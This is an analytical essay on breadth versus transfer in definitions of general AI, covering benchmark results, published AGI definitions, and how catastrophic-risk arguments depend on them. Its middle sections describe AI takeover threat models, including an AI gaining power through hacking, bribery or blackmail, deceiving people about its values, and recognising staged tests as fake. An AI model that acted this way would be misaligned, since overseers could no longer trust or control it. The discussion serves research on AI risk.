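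A longer list of benchmarks does not by itself show that a model will succeed on new tasks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a model which passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or may depend on conditions the tests share, such as familiar formats, short tasks and inputs that stay fixed. A new domain could lack all of these conditions at once. Better evidence would come from predictions that hold for tasks and models that appear later.

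A benchmark's subject may also be a poor guide to what its scores predict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that correlations between scores on common-sense tests and performance on related tasks were no longer significant after controlling for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks. A general-knowledge test, however, predicted success at reasoning about false beliefs. The study included too few models to rule out a modest effect, and common-sense scores helped predict some results for model families that the researchers had left out. But most of the predictive power seems to come from general capability, which leaves open the question of what that capability consists of.

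Success on known cases can overstate success on new ones, even within a single task. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), agents write programs that solve engineering problems, mostly in physics and fluid mechanics. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 52 on the public cases and 42 on held-out cases with different physical inputs. On the 22 tasks where it earned full marks on every public case, it averaged 67 on the held-out cases, well above its overall average of 42. A perfect public score therefore predicted better results on new cases, but it was far from guaranteeing full marks.

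### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Epoch AI proposed telling the deep world from the contingent one by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow general capability. It considered this difficult because outsiders do not know what a model trained on, and so do not know what is unusual for it, and because tests that top models fail tend to attract the most attention.

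ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a benchmark, and its most striking result is GPT-5.6 Sol's from July 2026. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on the benchmark's games. A person who had solved that conjecture would very probably do better than average on unfamiliar puzzles.

Much of this gap came from the harness. With OpenAI's settings, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled to 38.3%, somewhat below the estimated 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI also points to a video of Sol winning a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so it was less novel than its release date suggests.

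The case against using breadth as a proxy therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. General capability did predict the order of the models, since Sol scored far above its predecessor GPT-5.5 even with the standard harness. But Sol's results elsewhere would have been a poor guide to its actual score, because its performance in mathematics would still have led people to expect more than 38.3%.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the games in September, with the provider's settings, is consistent with both of Epoch AI's scenarios. A general improvement could have carried over to the games, or OpenAI could have trained the model on similar ones. Researchers could learn more by publishing forecasts before the next test, ARC-AGI-4, which is due in early 2027. If they first extend ADeLe's scales to interactive tasks, they could rate the new tasks from their descriptions and predict each model's score before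 any model has tried them.

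## Which notion do published definitions of general intelligence use?

A language model's scores on known tasks are only a rough guide to its success in new domains, so whether it counts as AGI can depend on whether the definition is based on breadth or transfer. Definitions also differ in scope and in how well a system must perform.

People used the term "artificial general intelligence" before they agreed on its meaning. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts that in 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Years later, the group learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, which hardly anyone had noticed.

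*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes two early definitions. Gubrud described systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, a definition based on breadth. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wanted systems that solve a variety of problems in a variety of contexts and also learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". This adds learning to breadth, but it is weaker than transfer, because the developers may have known about those problems when they built the system.

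### Useful work and wide use

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, divides this into three conditions: the system covers a wide range of work, does it better than people, and needs little supervision. The definition requires breadth across the economy but hardly any transfer to unseen domains, because almost all paid work already exists and developers can prepare for it.

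The Charter does not specify how to count "most". A system that outperformed people at every desk job and no physical one might meet the definition if we counted wages but not if we counted workers. Which work is valuable also changes, because the price of a task falls a lot when machines can do it cheaply, and people move on to other work. To keep outperforming people as work changes, a system would need some ability to learn new jobs, so transfer could matter in the long run even though the definition leaves it out.

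ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, citing Chollet's argument that developers can use data and built-in knowledge to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. The objection is sound for judging how intelligent a system is, but it has less force for predicting what will happen to jobs, because an employer who replaces a worker doesn't care how the machine got its skill.

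Profit is a much worse measure than work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which is a different category from AGI. Under the Act, such a model displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition uses breadth, with a low threshold and no comparison with people. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about $3 \times 10^{23}$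 operations, meets this criterion. A model trained with as many operations that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not count because its range of tasks is too narrow.

A low threshold suits regulators because they need to know which companies must document their models, and a company knows how much computing it used before anyone tests the model. Transfer appears in one place, an annex to the Act that lists what the Commission should consider when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. The list includes the model's adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks.

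### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical model of human abilities, with each ability worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
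| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

"On-the-spot reasoning" means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits, so it is the closest of the ten abilities to fluid intelligence. It is worth 10 of the 100 points, so a model that could not reason about anything new could still score 90. Induction is worth four of those points, deduction and understanding other minds two each, and planning and adaptation one each. In the adaptation test, the system sorts cards by a rule it isn't told, learning only whether each choice was right. This resembles the ARC games, where the player also has to discover the rules. GPT-5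 scored zero on the adaptation test, and mastering it would add only one point to a model's total.

Long-term memory storage also matters for transfer, because a system that forgets everything after each session cannot build up skill in a new domain. If it is included, about a fifth of the score concerns the ability to handle or learn new things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reaches the same classification and describes the definition's breadth as coverage of domains, not generalization beyond the training data. It also credits the definition with an advantage over most lists of tasks, since psychologists settled on the ten domains without AI in mind and a company therefore cannot drop the ones its model fails.

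The ten domains come from differences among people, which may not carry over to machines. The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Because the total is a plain average, a high score in mathematics can make up for having no memory. The researchers warn that a system scoring 90% with no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. If we took the tenth root of the scores' product instead of their average, GPT-5's total would be zero, because at least one of its scores is zero.

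Hendrycks and colleagues also don't give full credit for workarounds, such as keeping a whole project in working memory to make up for poor storage, or searching the web to make up for unreliable recall. They call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. To guard against contamination, they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. That tests new items within familiar tasks, so a good result would not show transfer to a new domain.

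### Learning itself

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans on problems that neither the system nor its developers anticipated. The definition centers on unseen tasks and, as in Chollet's formula, on how much experience the system needs to learn them. In a newer wording, AGI can acquire any skill a human can. This includes a form of breadth, but in what a system can learn rather than in what it already does.

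Pei Wang, who took part in the discussions that produced the name AGI, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited computing power and must respond in real time and accept tasks and information it was not built to expect. The definition includes neither a list of tasks nor a human standard. A program that sorts a list by a fixed method is not intelligent under this definition, however fast it runs, because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs and never adapts.

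This defines intelligence as transfer with practice, since a system that always lacks sufficient knowledge always faces somewhat unfamiliar situations. It separates intelligence from skill even more sharply than ARC Prize does. Under it, a child who knows very little can be highly intelligent, and an expert system that has stopped learning is not intelligent at all. But the definition gives no scale for comparing two systems that both adapt, and many animals satisfy it. It is more useful for deciding what kind of machine to build than for deciding whether a machine has human abilities. Whether language models satisfy it depends on whether adapting within a conversation counts, because most models' weights don't change between conversations.

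### Definitions that require both

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put breadth and transfer together in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One axis is performance, measured against people with the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
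| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The other axis, generality, divides systems into narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can therefore be superhuman and narrow, while Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general and emerging. Generality requires learning as one ability within that wide range, but Morris and colleagues do not say how new a skill has to be or how quickly the system must learn it. A developer could meet the requirement with skills it had prepared the system to learn.

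*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which shares some contributors with *Levels of AGI*, turns the general idea into a testing procedure. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as perception, memory and learning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks and tools to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report the system's percentile on each faculty separately, with no overall score.

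The private tasks are new to the system, but the ten faculties are public, so developers can prepare for each kind of ability. The procedure therefore measures breadth, and keeping the tasks private guards against contamination. Transfer would mostly show up in the learning faculty, which includes picking up languages and procedures, but Burnell and colleagues list learning among the areas that lack good tests.

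Beating the human median on every faculty in a profile is also harder than it may appear. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that does so on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, but few people beat the median on all ten. If scores on the faculties follow a normal distribution and correlate with each other at 0.5, which is about what human tests show, only one person in eleven would do so. A machine's profile can be flatter than almost anyone's in the sample, or far more uneven.

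### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they took general intelligence to mean breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each.

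They sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They argued that the best models had reached both. The highest tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, is beyond nearly all people, so they did not require it. They also denied that general intelligence needs perfection, a human-like design or a body, and cited Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

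Chen and colleagues' reply to one objection shows most clearly that they were asking what the models can do. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. In a passage quoted in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but if both masters take up Go, the one who needed only a year for chess is more likely to do well. Chollet would call that player more intelligent, other things being equal, because experience is in the denominator of his formula. The critics were asking how the models would cope with new tasks.

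In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus explicitly side with the critics. They argue that researchers introduced the term AGI for systems that stay competent and transfer what they know in unfamiliar situations, and that success on fixed sets of tasks was never enough. In their view, Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by weakening the definition.

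Among earlier definitions, Goertzel's supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues, but Gubrud's is about usefulness wherever people are needed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Hendrycks and colleagues as reaffirming the importance of generalization beyond benchmarks. The Hendrycks paper's advice on contamination supports this, but 80% of the score it proposes has little to do with unfamiliar problems.

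Some of their evidence that models lack transfer has held up better than the rest. They describe AI solutions to open problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. Their examples were Erdős problems, and AI has since solved much harder ones, though it is not yet clear how new the ideas in those proofs are. They also say that few companies report meaningful returns from AI, but this is better evidence about how companies adopt technology than about what the models can learn. Their better point is that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In one experiment, models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the models stayed confident and people held back. Agreement on familiar cases would therefore be a poor guide to how the models judge unfamiliar ones.

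In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made the related objection that a large enough lookup table could produce the right output for any typed input, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues had said that we judge other people by behaviour alone, so a stricter test for machines would be biased. Maudlin replied that we also know other people have ordinary human brains and are not cheating with a phone, and that this knowledge properly affects what we infer from their answers. Chollet makes the same argument about chess, but neither version shows that language models are lookup tables.

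Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition Chen and colleagues start from refers to what humans can do, yet they reject the requirement of a body as human-centred bias. They can leave out physical skills, as Morris and colleagues do, but then someone has to list the tasks that "almost all cognitive tasks" covers, and whether a system meets the definition depends on who writes the list.

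### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The dispute reached a wider public with the launch of GPT-6 Astra. At the launch press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that when a journalist then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived.

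AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced within days of these statements, came from a stronger internal model, and that Astra helped formalize and check it. Adding up everything a company's models can do would credit one system with the breadth of several.

ARC Prize did not call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking, according to The Next Web. Huxiu argues that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, since nobody would argue about a threshold that had been crossed. That does not follow, because the dispute may be about the word "general" rather than Astra.

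### One model, five verdicts

GPT-6 Astra now has a successor, but it has more public results of the kind needed to apply these definitions than any other model. The work scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Definition | What it counts | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Writes, programs, operates a computer, solves research mathematics | Met, as it was by much older models |
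| *Levels of AGI* | Percentile among skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, plus learning new skills | Strong on exams and coding, uneven on long office tasks; learns new games | At least "emerging"; "competent" is arguable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities, with 100% as AGI | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% | Probably not met, because of long-term memory |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of professional work | Not met |
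| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's settings; fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Passed the test; definition not shown to be met |

The negative verdict is firmest under the Charter's definition. Neither work test compares Astra directly with professionals, but Astra fails more than half of the office tasks in one of them, so it is hard to describe as better than people at most work. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) also finds no public evidence that Astra is superior at most economically valuable work. Astra's limited autonomy is a further obstacle. Huxiu reports that the length of task it can complete on its own drops from about 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

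Astra's result under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly a grader treats notes. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental way to keep notes and search its earlier work during long programming sessions. If the grader counts this as long-term storage, Astra's score could rise by several points. If the grader counts it as a contortion, the storage score could stay near zero.

In the spring of 2026 the best models seemed broad but poor at transfer, scoring close to experts on exams and below 1% on the ARC games. Astra shows nearly the opposite pattern, with its best result on a test of learning and its clearest failure on a measure of breadth. A definition based on transfer is therefore not always the stricter one. The widest gap in the table is between the AI Act and the Charter, which both count breadth, but the AI Act sets a low threshold and the Charter a high one. A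 claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived is therefore incomplete unless it states the threshold as well as the notion.

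## Which notion do arguments about catastrophic AI risk depend on?

In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, drew a distinction much like the one between breadth and transfer. His report *AGI safety from first principles*, which examines whether advanced AI could take control of the future from people, contrasts two routes to AGI. On the task-based route, developers optimize a system for each task. Ngo compares this with electricity, which has many uses but still requires somebody to design each appliance. On the generalization-based route, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them because it reuses what it learned elsewhere. His example was GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word and then did well on many other language tasks without further training.

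Ngo expected the task-based approach to make a lot of progress where data are plentiful. He was confident it would produce superhuman driverless cars first, and thought it might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. But a chief executive must set strategy, hire people and write speeches, and each decision depends on the company, its rivals and the wider world. Ngo thought it almost impossible to simulate all this, and there are far too few chief executives to supply the billions of practice steps that reinforcement learning often needs. He applied roughly the same argument to leading scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers. These are some of the most influential jobs, so an AI that could do them, and gain the power that comes with them, would probably have acquired those abilities by generalizing.

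This kind of generalization is weaker than strict transfer. Running a company may be new to a system, but its developers know what companies are and can prepare it for the job. The two routes have also merged since 2020. A current model learns from a huge amount of text and then practises on tasks that developers build for it. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments. Much now depends on whether anyone can build a useful environment for running a company.

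Ngo's main argument has four steps. People build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals conflict with human ones, and the AIs end up in control. Ngo also says an AI could gain power by seeking it as a means to another goal, by seeking it for its own sake, or by receiving it from people without trying to. Other arguments about catastrophe describe different ways of gaining power and differ in how general the AI has to be.

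### Winning where nobody prepared

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, relies heavily on transfer. They expect companies to build an AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of prediction and planning. They argue that training would give it goals its makers did not choose, that control of the Earth's resources would help it pursue almost any such goals, and that people would lose the resulting conflict. The claim about generality also supports this last step, because they expect the AI to win by methods its opponents have not thought of, much as a chess program beats a person who cannot foresee its moves.

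Suppose instead that the AI had expert skill in every known domain and almost none elsewhere. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so an AI that tried would face situations missing from its training, and its opponents would have reason to create more of them. Ordinary players soon found ways to beat OpenAI Five, for instance. The AI might still succeed through familiar methods such as hacking, bribery and blackmail, especially with thousands of copies working at once, but its victory would be much less certain than the book's title implies.

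Yudkowsky treats only some difficult feats as warnings. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, his 2021 written exchange with Ngo, he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was less fine with one designing nanomachines that protein-based factories could build. He called these different orders of problem and said only the second offers a path to decisive influence over the world. Claude's proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 is therefore compatible with his argument but gives it little support.

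In the same exchange, Ngo disagreed with Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a shallow memorizer of patterns. He saw a continuous spectrum between memorizing patterns and general intelligence, because a system that memorizes more and more patterns eventually has to understand them more abstractly. This is close to the argument from compression. If Ngo is right, developers who pursue breadth will get some transfer even without aiming for it, and an argument that depends on transfer will eventually apply to broad systems. The results so far support a modest version of this, since the strongest agents learned obscure programming languages with practice, while weaker agents that were about as good at familiar code did not.

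### When abilities spread further than values

Soares had made a more specific prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point in training, an AI's abilities would start to work in many domains it had not trained on, while the good behaviour its developers had taught it would not carry over. He argued that skill at reasoning tends to spread because the world corrects bad predictions and failed plans in every domain, but nothing in the world corrects an AI for having different aims from its makers.

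Human evolution is his main precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them minds that later invented rockets and contraception. But most people do not care about leaving as many descendants as possible, and they use contraception to have fewer.

The argument assumes that abilities transfer widely, that values transfer less well, and that the gap opens before developers can correct it. Without the first assumption there would be no turn, because a system confined to known domains would act only where developers could have trained and tested its behaviour. It might still behave badly there, but the cause would be poor training.

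Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed the precedent in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution adjusts genes once a generation and cannot directly control what a person learns during a lifetime. Once each generation could start from its parents' knowledge, human abilities grew much faster than evolution could respond. AI developers, by contrast, train a system's knowledge and behaviour directly, and the system already learns from humanity's accumulated text. On this view, AI training has no slow outer process for the system's abilities to outpace, so AI will not make a similar leap.

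Pope's reply is strong for a model that stops learning when its training ends. It is weaker for agents that keep notes, write their own tools and reuse them on later problems, because these agents keep gaining skills without further training of their behaviour. An AI that does AI research would further widen the gap between its skills and the training of its behaviour.

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024) that Soares has the order backwards. His reasons were that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and that language models learn a lot about human values from text before they can act competently. Soares could answer that an AI might understand our values perfectly without caring about them, and use that understanding to deceive us.

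凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has found signs that faulty practice environments contributed to some recent cases of misbehaviour. This gives some evidence about how values form, and it fits Pope's view that training shapes behaviour directly, though here the effect was bad. It provides little evidence about the sharp left turn, which concerns behaviour in domains that no environment covered.

Some safety plans depend on no such turn happening. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers assume that abilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort rise smoothly. They think developers could plausibly build powerful AI by 2030, so they favour safeguards that companies could quickly add to current methods. If abilities did suddenly spread to many new domains, the researchers would have much less time to find out which safeguards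 still worked.

### A few domains and a plan

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) requires less generality. The systems he considers outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans toward objectives, and understand reasonably well how power over people and the environment would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step of his argument would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

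| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
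| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Generality appears in the first step, where it means high skill in a few known domains plus the ability to plan. If we replaced this with the all-round superiority that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the first step would be less likely, but the fifth would be more likely because such a system would be harder to stop. A stronger assumption about generality therefore doesn't always lower the total.

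Breadth is enough for Carlsmith's argument if it covers the right domains and includes long-term planning. A system that is superb at persuasion but cannot plan would not qualify. In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo treats handling many environments, learning quickly, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months as three angles on generality. He thinks they are connected because a system can't rely on memorized shortcuts for any of them. GPT-6 Astra may show that a system can have one of these abilities without another, since it learned new games very efficiently but could not reliably work alone for long.

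Transfer also matters elsewhere in Carlsmith's argument. He has pointed out that nobody can safely test whether an AI would seize power when it has a real chance to. Developers can stage fake opportunities, but a capable AI might recognize them as fake. The AI may have practiced every skill it needs without ever having faced the situation that matters most, a real opportunity to seize power. Even an AI whose abilities don't transfer to unseen domains could therefore use them in ways its developers didn't expect.

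### Handing over the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the third of Ngo's ways of gaining power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies depend on workers, and governments on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI does more of this work better or more cheaply, each employer and agency has a reason to use it, and the pressure to serve human interests weakens. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to listen to taxpayers, and one that mostly taxed AI companies could be in the same position. Each change makes the others harder to resist, until people permanently lose their influence.

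In this scenario, AI has to be general enough to replace people in most of the work these institutions depend on. Breadth across known tasks is enough for that, and no AI has to seek power or do anything that nobody prepared it for. Narrow skill isn't enough, because people who lost their jobs in one field would still matter in others. The best agent failed on most Remote Labor Index projects, which suggests that AI is some way from replacing people this broadly, and the index leaves out physical work.

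A lack of transfer might slow the process. If a tenth of every job consisted of unfamiliar situations that AI handled badly, employers would still need people for them, but perhaps only a tenth as many, which would not give workers much bargaining power. The argument depends more on whether governments find other ways to protect people's influence, such as giving them ownership of AI companies, than on whether AI learns to handle the remaining unfamiliar situations.

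Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single powerful agent. These are many separate systems, each with a bounded task and limited resources. Some design and train new services when a new task appears. The collection is broad and, given development time, can transfer to new domains, but no single system needs a long-term plan of its own.

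If AI develops this way, the arguments of Carlsmith and of Yudkowsky and Soares lose an important premise. The services could still replace human workers, and a person could still use one for harm. Ngo doubted that the task-based approach would reach superhuman performance on a wide range of complex tasks. Companies also have a commercial reason to build broader systems, since customers like a single assistant that can handle a whole project. GPT-6 Astra, which is not a narrow system, wrote and directed its own narrow programs for an ARC game.

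### One dangerous skill

The argument from misuse does not depend on either notion of general intelligence. Its premises are that some people want to cause mass harm, that they lack the skill to do it, that AI can provide that skill and that safeguards fail to stop them. A system competent only in virology would be enough, and so would one that only found and exploited software flaws. Helping someone make a known pathogen would require no transfer to unseen domains, though designing a new one might require some. Breadth would help an attacker, because an attack also involves tasks such as buying equipment and avoiding the police, but people can do those parts themselves.

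AI research is the other narrow skill that could be catastrophic, because its product is better AI. The argument is that once AI can do most AI research, each generation of systems helps build a stronger one, and progress becomes too fast for people to check. Drexler considered the automation of research and development the most direct path to such an intelligence explosion, and said that it did not require an AGI agent that rewrites itself. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that further reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems.

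On this argument, narrow skill at AI research could produce systems with other abilities, possibly including transfer. This depends on AI research being a narrow skill, which is questionable. Making code run faster is easy to check, but choosing which question to pursue takes open-ended judgement, and the AI-written papers in Kapoor and colleagues' project failed on that kind of judgement. Ngo adds that even if an AI finds better algorithms very quickly, it may have to wait for enough computing power to train its successor.

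### What safety thresholds assume

Company safety frameworks fit the narrow-skill arguments best. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers similar ground and adds harmful manipulation. Each company sets a threshold in each domain and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise proposes identifying dangerous abilities in advance and restricting access to them.

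Testing for dangerous abilities domain by domain works if someone can name the dangerous domains beforehand and the tests reveal what a model can do. A system with strong transfer could be dangerous in a domain that nobody listed. Even in a listed domain, a test can miss an ability by giving the model too little help. GPT-5.4 seemed very bad at Brainfuck until it could keep files and run its programs freely, so a safety test that allowed only a few tries would have missed almost all of its ability.

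Named domains are still a sensible place to start. There are probably only a few ways for an AI to kill very many people, and most of them involve biology, computers or control over people. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so a model with a dangerous skill in an untested domain will usually score well in the tested ones. A threshold for AI research helps too, because a model can reach it before anyone knows what abilities that research will produce. OpenAI's framework also lists areas for study that did not yet have good tests, such as autonomy over long periods.

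Governments have used training compute, a measure not tied to any domain, to identify potentially risky AI models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. An American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above $10^{26}$. The case for such thresholds is that training compute roughly indicates a model's abilities and risks. Caputo (2025) explains that this approach suited the years when companies mainly scaled up pretraining, because regulators could see who was buying chips and energy and roughly predict what a larger training run would produce. The prediction is less reliable when more of a model's ability comes from other sources.

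### A limit on how well models predict

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested replacing the amount of computing with its result. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, in which $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token after reading the ones before it,

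$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i .$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Companies would not go below a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that Pachocki gave. The last column assumes natural logarithms and converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

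| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that most modern AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. This applies the argument from compression to a whole model. A compressor that predicts its texts better has found more of the structure they share, and that structure may help with tasks no text describes. But the test of prediction uses new passages from familiar kinds of writing, so it measures breadth, with each domain weighted by its share of the test data.

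OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to companies that did not.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called this measure an excellent research tool, but found three problems with using it as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网 gives the capability scores Kaplan cited for several OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149,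 so a limit based on this measure would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o had about the same pretraining loss as o3 but scored 127.

The ARC puzzles strengthen this objection. The version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 far outscored GPT-4o on the first set, though its training on public puzzles may account for part of the difference. Even so, one of the largest recorded gains on a test of unfamiliar rules came with almost no change in how well the underlying model predicted text, so a company tracking only perplexity would have missed it.

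Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks like this, but worry about subtler ones and about honest changes in training method that make the figures hard to compare.

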